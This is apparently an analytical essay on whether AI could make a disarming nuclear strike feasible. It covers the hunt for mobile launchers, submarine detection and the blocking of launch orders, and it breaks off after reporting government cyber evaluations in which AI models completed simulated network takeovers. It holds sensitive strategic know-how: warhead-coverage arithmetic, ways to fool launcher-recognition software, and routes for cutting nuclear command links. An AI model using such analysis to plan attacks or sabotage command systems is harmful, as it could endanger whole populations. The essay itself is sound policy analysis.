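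The coalition had expected to destroy many launchers on the first night by bombing the fixed sites, but Iraq had already hidden its mobile launchers and never used those sites. The coalition then planned to catch launchers as they prepared to fire. According to *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001), a study for the research organisation RAND, Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to set up and launch a Scud. Iraqi crews had cut this to under half an hour. They also avoided radio signals, probably taking their orders by landline or courier, and put out decoys that UN inspectors on the ground could not tell from real launchers at more than 25 yards.

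That left the minutes after a launch, when the flame revealed the launcher's position. More than four-fifths of the launches happened at night, and patrolling aircrews saw 42 of them. They located the target well enough to drop a bomb in only eight cases. The Air Force survey attributes this to the aircraft's sensors, because a launcher looked much like any other truck on radar and infrared. Knowing the launch point to within a square mile was generally not enough. The Air Force had already seen this problem in late 1990, when it tested strike aircraft at night against a real Scud launcher. Even with the exact coordinates, crews reported that the launcher was "virtually impossible to find".

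British and American special forces then searched western Iraq on the ground. When a British team found a target, its report went to a control centre in Riyadh, then to a radar aircraft, then to a strike aircraft. The bombs arrived 50 minutes or more after the sighting. Time's *Iraq*, a later account of the hunt, reports that launchers could leave a site in as little as six minutes.

The hunt may have disrupted the Iraqi crews. They fired 4.7 missiles a day in the first week and 1.5 a day afterwards, although the rate rose again towards the end. Rosenau doubts that the ground teams deserve much credit. After the first week, Iraq fired at about the same rate from the west, where the teams were operating, as from the south, where they were not.

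A disarming strike would be easier than the coalition's search in one way and harder in two others. An attacker willing to use a nuclear warhead would not need to see the launcher, because the warhead would destroy it anywhere in a given square mile. But the coalition's best clues were the flames of missiles already in flight, and it could keep trying for six weeks even if it failed every night. A disarming strike has to succeed before any missile is launched.

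### How far a launcher can drive

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, keep track of it and hit it before it moves away. Even a perfect detection loses value quickly. If a launcher drives at speed *v* for a time *t* after the last report, and can go in any direction, it may be anywhere in a circle of area

A = π(vt)²

A launcher driving at 60 km/h can be 30 km away after half an hour, which leaves the attacker about 2,800 square km to search. After five minutes it can be only 5 km away, and the search area is about 80 square km. The area grows with the square of both the delay and the launcher's speed, so a launcher that drives twice as fast makes the attacker search four times the area. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* cites a Pentagon estimate, based on the same formula, that a Scud launcher that drove five miles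 in ten minutes could be anywhere in 78 square miles (about 200 square km).

An attacker with nuclear weapons could bombard the whole circle. Suppose, for illustration, that one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km. The table gives the minimum number of warheads needed to destroy a single launcher driving at 60 km/h. The number needed would be higher on open ground, because the warheads' 3 km circles have to overlap to leave no gaps.

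| Time since last report | Possible area, open ground | Warheads, open ground | Warheads, one road with no turnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 sq km | 1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 79 sq km | 3 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 314 sq km | 12 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 2,827 sq km | 100 | 10 |
| 50 minutes | 7,854 sq km | 278 | 17 |

If location reports were half an hour old, the United States would need 19,800 warheads to cover Russia's 198 mobile launchers on open ground, more than five times its total stockpile. Its 1,770 deployed warheads would be enough only if the reports were less than about nine minutes old, and none would be left for silos.

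A launcher is easier to find if it stays on roads. On a single road it can only have gone forwards or back, so the distance to search grows in proportion to the delay, while on open ground the area grows with the square of the delay. A network of roads falls between the two columns, and the more junctions it has, the closer it comes to open ground. A heavy truck also cannot use steep slopes or weak bridges, and it drives more slowly off the road. At 15 km/h, it could be anywhere within about 180 square km after half an hour, instead of 2,800. But the forests and towns that slow the truck also give it places to hide.

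The relevant delay runs from the last report of the launcher's position until the weapon lands, so it includes the weapon's flight time. Even if a satellite found the launcher at the moment the attacker fired an intercontinental missile, the 30-minute row of the table would apply, because the launcher could move while the missile was in flight. The attacker can avoid this problem by using weapons based closer, by steering them in flight towards a launcher it is still tracking, or by striking while the launcher is parked. A parked launcher whose crew suspects nothing is almost as easy to hit as a silo, and much easier to destroy.

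The crew's safety then depends on warning. If the order to move reached a launcher 10 minutes after the attacker fired and the crew drove off at once, the launcher would have 20 minutes to get away, and the attacker would need at least 45 warheads to cover the open ground it could reach. A government with mobile missiles can therefore respond to a warning by moving them instead of firing them. This is a considerable advantage over silos, because if the alarm is false, the government has only moved its launchers unnecessarily.

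### What better sensors and AI change

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Lieber and Press argue that technology is making it harder to protect arsenals by hiding them. They conclude that deterrence is not permanent, and that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, International Security's policy brief on their article, acknowledges that finding mobile forces remains a major challenge, but notes that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have all improved since the Scud hunt. A review of the article for ISSF, a forum on security studies, emphasises the change from occasional pictures to continuous monitoring, with data sent in real time.

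Radar satellites can detect launchers through cloud and darkness, which crews would otherwise use to hide their movements. Since Lieber and Press wrote, private companies have begun operating fleets of small radar satellites alongside those of governments. A satellite in low orbit soon passes over the horizon, and its path is predictable, so a crew that knows its schedule can wait for it to leave before moving. The longest gap between passes therefore determines how far a launcher can move unseen. In a 20-minute gap, it could move up to 20 km. Shortening the gap to two minutes would limit it to 2 km, but a constellation that dense would be expensive. Drones can fill the gaps if they survive, which is more likely over a country with weak air defences.

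More sensors also produce more data than people can examine, a problem Lieber raised in an Inside Science report on North Korea. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that analysing such data is "a proven application of AI systems". States probably have many pictures of each other's launchers, some from public parades, and could use them to train software to recognise the vehicles. Winter-Levy thinks this could shrink the area an attacker has to search and bombard by orders of magnitude.

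AI would help most with identifying launchers and handling reports. Much of the 50-minute delay in Iraq came from passing messages between people, which software could do in seconds. Software could also combine radar images, intercepted signals and road maps to predict where a launcher was going. It would not make satellites arrive sooner or warheads fly faster, and it could not recognise a launcher that no sensor had seen. A superintelligence might design better sensors and weapons, but the attacker would still have to build and deploy them.

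Identification is also harder than a high accuracy score suggests, because launchers are rare. A country might have 200 launchers and a million other large trucks. A classifier that recognised 99.9 per cent of the launchers but mistook one in a thousand of the other trucks for a launcher would flag about 200 launchers and 1,000 ordinary trucks, so five out of six alarms would be false. A second sensor could remove most of the false alarms. If it wrongly confirmed only one per cent of them, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first sensor's, about ten would remain.

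Tracking the launchers is harder still, because the attacker must keep all of them in view at the same time. Suppose it loses sight of each Russian launcher for a total of one hour a month, at random times. The chance that all 198 are in view at a given moment is then about 76 per cent. For China's 432 launchers it is about 55 per cent. These gaps are manageable in peacetime, because an attacker that knew which launchers it had lost could wait until it found them again. They are much more serious in a crisis, when waiting may be impossible and the launchers move more often. The worst case is that the attacker is following a different truck and believes it is the launcher.

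### Decoys and other ways to hide

In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, lists some of the defender's countermeasures, drawing on a paper by Thomas MacDonald, a researcher now at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Many are cheap, such as covering stretches of road with netting, building decoys, and moving in short bursts between bridges and tunnels. Winter-Levy adds that driving faster makes a first strike harder, which follows from the area formula. In a crisis the defender could also attack satellites to create gaps in coverage, though this would be provocative and might look like the start of a war.

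*Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002) found that hiding among civilian traffic, buildings and woods had worked in both the Gulf War and Kosovo, particularly for long-range mobile missiles. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together. Lieber himself expects North Korea to develop countermeasures.

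Dispersing launchers makes them harder to count, since they are easiest to count when parked in their garrisons. A launcher in a mountain tunnel is invisible and hard to destroy, but an attacker who saw it go in can watch the exits or try to block them. If the tunnel has several exits and several identical trucks come out, the attacker has to identify the launchers all over again. Jamming can hide a vehicle from radar or cut the link between a drone and its operators. It may also reveal that something worth hiding is nearby, unless the defender jams many empty places too.

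A defender can also try to fool the software that the attacker uses to recognize launchers. If that software was trained on vehicles seen in parades and exercises, the defender can parade vehicles that differ from the real launchers, or change the real launchers' shape or heat signature in wartime. It can also add patterns that cause image-recognition software to make mistakes a person would not. If a trick worked, the software would make the same mistake on many launchers, and the attacker might not discover this until the strike. But a defender that cannot see the software has to guess which tricks will work, so it too could be overconfident.

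Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that AI may help the hider more than the seeker because it can also produce and coordinate deception. Such a system, which he calls a "fog of war machine", could coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and the movements of real launchers so that the attacker's sensors showed a consistent but false picture. On this view, two countries with equally good AI might know less about each other's forces than they do today.

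The main reply is that a decoy has to fool several kinds of sensor at once. An inflatable truck may look right to a camera but give off the wrong heat and leave no tracks. If a decoy deceived each of three sensors nine times in ten, and its failures were independent, it would deceive all three only 73 per cent of the time. It would also have to keep deceiving them for weeks under continuous surveillance. A decoy that good might need a real chassis, an engine and a crew, which would make it far more expensive than the ones Iraq used.

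This reply holds for cheap decoys, but the defender does not need every decoy to pass as a launcher. The attacker has to be almost certain that a vehicle is a decoy before ignoring it, because one missed launcher could destroy one of its cities. The defender can therefore also make real launchers look like decoys. If the attacker hits everything suspicious, the decoys use up its weapons. With tracking reports five minutes old, attacking Russia's 198 launchers would take about 600 warheads. Four decoys for each launcher would raise that to nearly 3,000, which is more than the United States has deployed.

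Geist argues more convincingly that an attacker would lack confidence in having found every launcher than that it would fail to find them. An attacker with much better AI might find them all, and the defender would not know that its tricks had failed. But the attacker would have to trust a result that it could not check. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A sensible president would want to know how many of the launchers had been misidentified, since fuel trucks were mistaken for launchers during the Scud hunt.

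### Russia, China and North Korea

Russia has the strongest protection of the three. It has fewer mobile launchers than China, but all of them carry intercontinental missiles ready to fire, and they can hide in a huge territory with large forests. Russia also has early-warning sensors that could tell crews to scatter and air defences that would make continuous drone patrols difficult. An attacker would depend mainly on satellites and weapons fired from far away, a combination that makes the area problem worst.

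China's conventional DF-26 launchers, nearly half of its mobile force, are better decoys than manufactured ones because they are real launchers with real crews. But China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, so in peacetime it has the same weakness as Pakistan and Israel. Once China had moved the warheads out of storage, the attacker would have to find all the mobile launchers, and Chinese early warning would help their crews escape.

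North Korea is the easiest case. It covers about 120,000 square km, only around one and a half times the area of western Iraq that the special forces had to search. American and South Korean aircraft can watch much of the country from outside its borders. North Korea is not known to have satellites that detect missile launches, so its crews might have little or no warning of an attack, and nearby weapons could reach them in minutes. Mountains and tunnels would protect some launchers, but the mountains also limit the roads that heavy trucks can use.

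Even so, North Korea has 150 or more launchers, several times as many as Iraq had in 1991. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the rest, its chance of destroying all 150 would be about 22 per cent. North Korea has some 60 warheads, so it could not arm every launcher. If 60 launchers carried one warhead each, and the attacker targeted every launcher because it could not tell which were armed, its chance of destroying all the armed ones would be about 55 per cent. Most of North Korea's missiles have shorter ranges, so South Korea and Japan would bear much of the risk if a US attack failed.

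## Finding and following missile submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to disarm because they can stay submerged for months and an attacker may never detect them. If one is detected, however, the area it could be in grows slowly, because a submarine on patrol moves much more slowly than a missile truck. Half an hour after detection, a submarine travelling at 5 knots (about 9 km/h) can be anywhere within about 67 square km, compared with about 2,800 square km for a truck crossing open ground at 60 km/h.

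### How the sea hides a submarine

American missile submarines patrol alone in the Atlantic and Pacific, with tens of millions of square km to hide in. British and French submarines also use the open ocean. Russia and China keep theirs in bastions, seas near home where their own aircraft, ships and attack submarines can drive off hunters. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) places the Russian bastions in the Barents and Kara seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and the Chinese ones mainly in the South China and Yellow seas.

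Sea water conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves, and it absorbs high frequencies fastest. The depth over which a signal loses about two-thirds of its strength is roughly

d = 250 / √f

with d in metres and the frequency f in hertz. For the very low frequency radio that carries launch orders to submarines, at around 20,000 Hz, d is a little under 2 metres. For a satellite's radar, at a billion hertz or more, it is about a centimetre. Blue light does better, but even the clearest ocean water takes away about 2 per cent of it per metre.

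Sound travels much farther. In deep water, the warm layer near the surface and the dense water far below both bend sound back towards the depths in between, and low-frequency sound can follow this channel for hundreds of kilometres. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes how the US Navy used this effect during the Cold War. Microphones on the seabed roughly located Soviet submarines passing between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and aircraft and attack submarines then narrowed down their positions. Stefanick quotes David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, as saying "we could do a body count" of Soviet missile submarines.

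Newer submarines are far quieter. Builders isolate the machinery from the hull, improve the propellers and add coatings that absorb sonar pulses. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine, HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with, about 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

### Passive and active sonar

Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Stefanick reproduces estimates from a 2021 Chinese navy study of the Miyako Strait, one of China's main routes to the Pacific. An array of microphones towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km and a fast one at 3 to 49 km. A much larger array on the seabed would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 km and a fast one at 50 to 90 km. These ranges are calculated rather than measured in trials. The strait is about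 250 km wide, so detecting slow submarines across its full width would take two seabed arrays in the best conditions and 25 in the worst.

The sea causes much of the variation. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can change by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. East of Hainan, where China has a submarine base, a small change of direction can make a sound 100 to 1,000 times fainter. Most false alarms come from ships, and a defender can cause more by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

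Passive arrays also must be large. The low frequencies that travel farthest have long wavelengths (15 metres at 100 Hz), and an array must span many wavelengths to show where a sound comes from. An article from the Naval Submarine League, an American association of submarine supporters, concludes that seabed and towed arrays will therefore gain more than small drones from better passive sonar.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it works even against a silent submarine. Pimpale estimates that low-frequency systems, which use a mile-long towed array, have a range of roughly 50 to 100 km, though the exact figures are secret. In the shallow Yellow Sea, a higher-frequency sonar reaches only 3.5 to 5 km. Echoes from the seabed, wrecks and shoals of fish cause most of the false alarms.

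The larger drawback of active sonar is that it gives away its own position. The pulse only has to reach the submarine, but the echo also has to travel back, so the submarine can hear the sonar long before the sonar can detect it, and the captain can turn away. This matters less to a country searching its own bastion, because it does not need to hide. It can also place the receivers away from the transmitter, so that an intruder hears the pulses but cannot tell where the receivers are.

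### Magnetic fields and wakes

A steel submarine slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Stefanick gives a detection range of about 1 km, and some developers of quantum sensors claim 6 km. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor has to be 1,000 times as sensitive to reach ten times as far. Wrecks and magnetic rocks cause false alarms. A more sensitive sensor picks up more of them and is also easier to fool with decoys.

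Radar satellites can detect a submerged submarine only by its effects on the sea surface. A moving submarine leaves turbulence, underwater waves and small temperature changes, which sometimes alter the surface enough for radar to record a wake. American and Soviet scientists studied this method from the 1970s onwards. But a Chinese simulation that Stefanick cites found that the chance of detection falls sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, when the wind is strong, or when the radar's distance is large relative to its speed, as it is for satellites. Missile submarines on patrol are normally slow and deep. Ships' wakes and natural underwater waves also cause false alarms, and a defender can use jammers to create more.

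Stefanick finds no evidence that radar can reliably detect submarines under those conditions. It might work better against attack submarines moving quickly through shallow water, which would help the defender of a bastion.

### Lasers in orbit

In June 2026 Pimpale claimed that lasers of certain frequencies can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, and that satellites carrying such lasers could find even stationary submarines in clear weather. The technique, called lidar, sends a pulse of light into the water and times the reflection. A submarine can be detected because light reflected off its hull returns sooner than light from deeper water.

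Basic optics supports this claim only in unusually clear water. Light has to cross 400 metres of water to reach a submarine 200 metres down and return to the surface. At a loss of 2 per cent per metre, about one photon in 3,200 survives the trip. A one-joule pulse of blue light contains about 2.4 billion billion photons. If the whole pulse hit the submarine, a satellite 500 km up with a one-metre telescope would catch about one in a trillion of the survivors, or several hundred photons. The dark hull and losses in the detector would greatly reduce that number, and the telescope would also pick up light scattered by the water. In coastal water, with a loss of 10 per cent per metre, only about one photon from each pulse would get back to the surface, and the telescope would almost certainly miss it.

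Stefanick draws on a published simulation of lidar from orbit, in which a usable signal from the ocean required at least about one joule per pulse. Five joules would approach the limit for eye safety. A satellite moves at about 7 km a second, so hitting a submarine 10 metres wide with three pulses would take about 2,000 one-joule pulses a second, or 2 kilowatts of laser power. Even if each satellite covered a strip 100 metres wide, searching 10 million square km every hour would take about 4,000 satellites over that water at all times.

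The 200-metre figure is therefore an optimistic limit for clear water, and no one has shown that range from orbit. According to Stefanick, no one has demonstrated a sensor with the detection rate, false-alarm rate and frequent coverage needed to track submarines from space. Any object about 10 metres across would cause a false alarm. Clouds cover between half and four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait, and they block the laser completely.

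In his longer essay, Pimpale accepts that cloud is a problem and suggests an attacker could wait for a clear day, but the weather would have to be clear over every submarine at once. Submarines can also dive below the claimed range of 200 metres where the sea is deep enough. The Yellow Sea is at most 140 metres deep, so a submarine there is always within that range, but the water is murky and often under cloud. Neither lasers nor radar can penetrate sea ice, which protects Russian submarines in the Arctic.

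### Swarms of underwater drones

A drone can carry sonar or a magnetic sensor close to a submarine, so an attacker could try to make up for the sensors' short range by using many drones. The table shows the minimum number of sensors needed to watch 1 million square km at once, ignoring overlaps. Watching the open ocean where American submarines patrol would take at least ten times as many.

| Sensor | Range | Sensors per million sq km |
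|---|---|---|
| Magnetic sensor, established range | 1 km | 318,000 |
| Magnetic sensor, claimed range | 6 km | 8,800 |
| Towed passive array, slow submarine | 1 to 6 km | 8,800 to 318,000 |
| Seabed passive array, slow submarine | 5 to 63 km | 80 to 12,700 |
| Low-frequency active sonar | 50 to 100 km | 32 to 127 |

The sensors with the longest ranges need equipment too large for a small drone, so a swarm of small drones would have to rely on the shorter-range sensors in the upper rows of the table. Each drone would also have to report what it found, but radio does not work under water, sound can reveal the drone's position, and surfacing takes time.

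Drones also run out of power. The Russian design bureau Rubin advertises a range of about 1,400 km for its Surrogat, a large drone that can imitate a submarine. At 5 knots, it would cover that distance in about six days. Following one submarine through a two-month patrol would therefore take about ten drones in succession, and each would have to find the submarine before the previous one left. Stefanick expects drones to help defenders more than attackers for the next decade or two, because a defender can recharge them near its own coast and does not need them to be stealthy. Pimpale emphasises that drones are much cheaper and faster to build than attack submarines, and attract less attention.

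### From one detection to continuous tracking

Searching for a moving target is slower than searching for a stationary one, because it can move into water that the hunter has already checked. If one complete sweep of the area takes time T, the chance of having found a randomly moving submarine after time t is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

The chance of finding a particular submarine after one sweep is 63 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes three times as long as one sweep, and reaching 99 per cent takes 4.6 times as long. Suppose ten attack submarines, each moving at 10 knots and detecting anything within 5 km, search a bastion of 1 million square km. One sweep would take about 22 days, and reaching 95 per cent would take 67 days. The model leaves out false alarms and any attempt by the submarine to evade the searchers.

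The defender also searches for intruders. If its sensors find them at rate *a*, and an intruder finds the missile submarine at rate *b*, the chance that the defender succeeds first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is three times *b*, the defender succeeds first 75 per cent of the time. It can raise *a* by adding sensors, which is easier near its own coast.

Finding the submarine once is not enough, because ten hours later it could be anywhere in a circle of about 27,000 square km. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a submarine within 2.25 miles (3.6 km), so covering that circle would take about 650 of them, more than China's stockpile of warheads. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also identifies scarce warheads as a limit, and a particularly severe one for China.

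False alarms make submarines even harder to track. Suppose a satellite searches the area every three hours and produces one false contact per 1,000 square km. In three hours the submarine could have moved anywhere within about 2,400 square km, so the next pass would show two or three false contacts that could just as well be the submarine, plus the submarine itself if the satellite detected it. After five passes, there would be more than 400 possible paths. Searching every 90 minutes would cut the area to about 600 square km and make the right path much easier to pick out. More computing power cannot replace those extra passes. Stefanick notes that tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing once false alarms are frequent enough.

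A hunter can avoid these gaps by staying close behind the submarine. But passive sonar gives only the direction of a sound, so the hunter has to manoeuvre to work out the distance, which requires moving faster than its target without becoming noisy. American submarines could follow Soviet ones this way during the Cold War. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China. Waiting outside a port would avoid the need to search, but it would put the hunter where the defender has most of its sensors.

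### Holding every submarine at once

As with mobile launchers, the attacker has to locate all the submarines at once, because the first loss would warn the defender. Pimpale estimates that the United States normally has eight or nine missile submarines at sea. If an attacker could track each of eight submarines 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would be tracking all eight at once only 43 per cent of the time. Britain normally has one at sea, so the same attacker would be tracking it 90 per cent of the time.

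Following more submarines also makes discovery more likely. If each of eight followers has a 5 per cent chance of being noticed, the chance that the defender notices at least one is about 34 per cent. A missile submarine can help expose a follower by crossing a line of its own side's sensors, which the follower must then cross too. During the Cold War, CIA analysts called this "delousing".

A single hunter might be gathering intelligence, but a government that discovered one behind every missile submarine it had at sea would have good reason to suspect preparations for an attack. It might send more submarines to sea or put its other weapons on higher alert. Discovery doesn't have to lead to war. The Soviet Union knew that American submarines were following its missile submarines, and it responded by keeping them in bastions. But the Soviet Union also had a large nuclear force on land, while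 all of Britain's nuclear weapons are carried by submarines.

A conventional naval war could cause the same alarm, because American forces hunting Chinese attack submarines could also threaten China's missile submarines in the same waters. David Logan, whose study Stefanick quotes, suggests that the United States may have to limit such operations to reduce the risk of nuclear use. The purpose of lidar satellites can also be unclear. Pimpale argues that building a constellation of them would signal an intention to disarm a rival, but China has proposed orbital lidar for an ocean-science mission called Guanlan.

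### What AI can and cannot add

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the most plausible use of AI is to combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites with intercepted communications and reports from spies. This works because a submarine's signal appears in every recording, while much of the noise differs from one recording to the next. If software could recognise a sound ten times fainter against the background, the range of a passive sonar in deep open water would roughly triple, for example from 5 to 16 km. But rising background noise could cancel this gain. According to Stefanick, growing ship traffic has recently made the Barents Sea about ten times noisier each decade.

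AI could also steer drones around fishing nets and reefs, decide where a swarm should search next, and design better sensors. As on land, it could not make satellites pass overhead more often or recognise something no sensor had detected. The drones would also still need power.

A superintelligence might discover an unknown method. An article from the Naval Submarine League examines an imaginary detector that could locate every submarine from long range, and assumes that it would still have to obey physics and information theory. Pimpale suggests detecting neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and that pass through almost anything, which also makes them hard to detect. If a reactor emits 10¹⁸ neutrinos per second, as he estimates, a detector with 50,000 tons of water, about the size of Japan's Super-Kamiokande, would register roughly one every six weeks from a submarine 100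 km away. He hopes that new detection methods could make the equipment far smaller, but calls part of this speculative.

### The dispute over transparent oceans

People who expect missile submarines to become easy to find rarely rely on a single invention. Pimpale accepts that no detection system would be decisive alone, but thinks AI could make it cheap to build them all and combine their data. If AI removes enough delays in design and manufacturing, he expects the attacker could learn the locations of nearly all missile submarines within two to four years. The defender could not build new submarines that quickly.

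China is already building parts of such a system. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a network with five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space, under a strategy called Transparent Ocean. In joint exercises near Vladivostok, Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time. Horowitz (2026), a former Pentagon official, told a congressional commission that China could take the lead in new undersea systems because it has more industrial capacity than the United States and is more willing to deploy imperfect equipment. He was most concerned about narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait, where American missile submarines do not need to go.

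Former American officials also take the possibility seriously. In March 2026, ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* featured Pranay Vaddi, who had directed arms control policy at the National Security Council, and Chris McGuire, who had worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department. They discussed what it would mean for missile submarines if future AI made the oceans transparent.

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) is the newest argument that missile submarines will stay hard to find. It reviews the proposed technologies and concludes that only applying AI to passive sonar can improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years, largely because defenders can use the same sensors, drones and decoys more cheaply near home.

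Stefanick also assumes that the United States, China and Russia will improve their technology at similar rates. Pimpale disputes this, because a country far ahead in AI might develop new sensors before its rival could respond. If he is right, much of the argument that countermeasures will protect submarines fails, and the defender would have to rely on physical limits to detection. Sea water would still block radar and most laser light, and submarines built before the AI lead would be as quiet as before. Those limits seem strong enough to protect submarines in the open ocean against any method known today, though protection is less certain in shallow seas.

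Cote (2019) argues that whether submarines are becoming harder to hide depends on who owns them, who is hunting them and where. China's are probably the most exposed, because it has only six and they have to pass sensors operated by the United States and Japan to reach the open Pacific. In 2009 US naval intelligence also rated them noisier than Russia's Akula attack submarines. They have since become quieter, and a retired American intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy could not count on finding them when a crisis began. Russia's newer submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones, and ice and a strong navy protect them.

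British and French missile submarines can hide in the open ocean, but there are few of them to find. Each country uses a single base for them, so a hunter knows where every patrol begins.

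## Blocking the order to retaliate

Even a missile submarine that nobody can find needs an order before it fires. An attacker could therefore leave a rival's weapons intact and block the order, by killing the leaders who can give it, cutting them off from their forces, or sabotaging the equipment that transmits it. This looks easier than hunting launchers, because a state may have hundreds of weapons but only a few people who can authorize their use, and an attacker can use software to disrupt a network without locating any submarines.

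In more ambitious versions of the idea, a superintelligence remotely deactivates the weapons themselves. There is no public evidence that any nuclear state has built weapons that accept such a command, and every state has an obvious reason not to. Goldstein and Salib's objection that nuclear weapons are simple machines, independent of computer networks, applies most strongly to this version. A more realistic target is nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures by which leaders order or withhold a launch.

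### How a launch order travels

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear attack. The president consults military commanders, chooses a plan and reads out a code from a card to prove their identity. A command centre then broadcasts a short coded message to the crews, who check it against codes in their safes. Silo missiles normally fire only after crews in two underground launch centres turn their keys. A submarine crew also needs a code sent with the order.

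The order goes out over landlines, satellites and several kinds of radio, and a crew needs only one good copy. If the command centres on the ground are gone, aircraft can take over. The Navy's E-6B trails a wire antenna several kilometres long to reach submarines, and it can also launch silo missiles by radio. From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force kept a command post in the air at all times.

An accidental failure in 2010 shows why the backups matter. That October, a hardware fault at a base in Wyoming cut the crews' contact with 50 silo missiles, about a ninth of the American land-based force, for most of an hour. One faulty component was enough to cut off all 50, which would encourage a saboteur, but the fault did not affect the airborne backup, and the Air Force said it could still have launched the missiles from the air.

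Russia has a backup system for ordering retaliation if its leaders are dead. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on the account of a former Soviet missile officer, describes the system, called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. In a crisis the leadership can switch it on. A small crew in a deep bunker then watches for a loss of contact with the military leadership and for sensor readings that indicate nuclear explosions on Russian soil. If both occur, the crew can fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order as they fly over the country. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

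Britain relies on letters that each new prime minister writes to the commanders of its four missile submarines. The letters are identical, and each stays in a safe on board. A commander who concludes that the British government no longer exists opens the letter and follows it. The options reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, joining an ally's forces and using the commander's own judgement. British crews can fire without a code from shore, so a submarine could still retaliate even if an attacker destroyed every transmitter in the country.

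Killing leaders would therefore do less to prevent retaliation than it seems to, and it may remove the only people who could call it off or negotiate an end to the war. Cutting the links quietly would not meet Perimeter's requirement that nuclear explosions be detected, at least as Hoffman describes the system, but it would leave the Russian leaders alive, suspicious and looking for another way to send orders. Adding a nuclear strike would meet that requirement.

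Every nuclear state wants its weapons to fire whenever the leader orders it and never otherwise, but these aims conflict. Strict central control prevents unauthorised launches but makes a launch order easier to block. China is probably more exposed to this than Russia or Britain, because its top leadership keeps tight control and its forces store most warheads apart from the missiles. Britain has the fewest submarines for an attacker to find, but it may be the hardest nuclear state to disarm by cutting communications.

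The attacker also has to block every route the order could take. If it has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each of five routes, independently of the others, its chance of blocking all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. As with strikes on launchers, a fault shared by several routes, for example in software or a power supply, would raise that chance.

### What AI systems have done in cyber tests

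Much of the best public evidence on AI hacking comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

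A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial control equipment. No model had solved Cooling Tower before. These were easy targets by military standards because the models started with network access, faced no defenders, and were not penalized for setting off alarms.

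On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified its model GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In tests by experts, Astra built a working attack on a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

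The classification is OpenAI's own judgement, though the company had little to gain from overstating a danger that delayed its product. For nuclear command, it matters more that Astra was working on software it could run and examine. A model can try thousands of ideas on its own copy of a browser, but nobody outside the Russian military has a copy of Perimeter.

AISI then tested Astra on Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger protection and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the number of completed runs at 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools.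 Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

### How a command network differs from a test network

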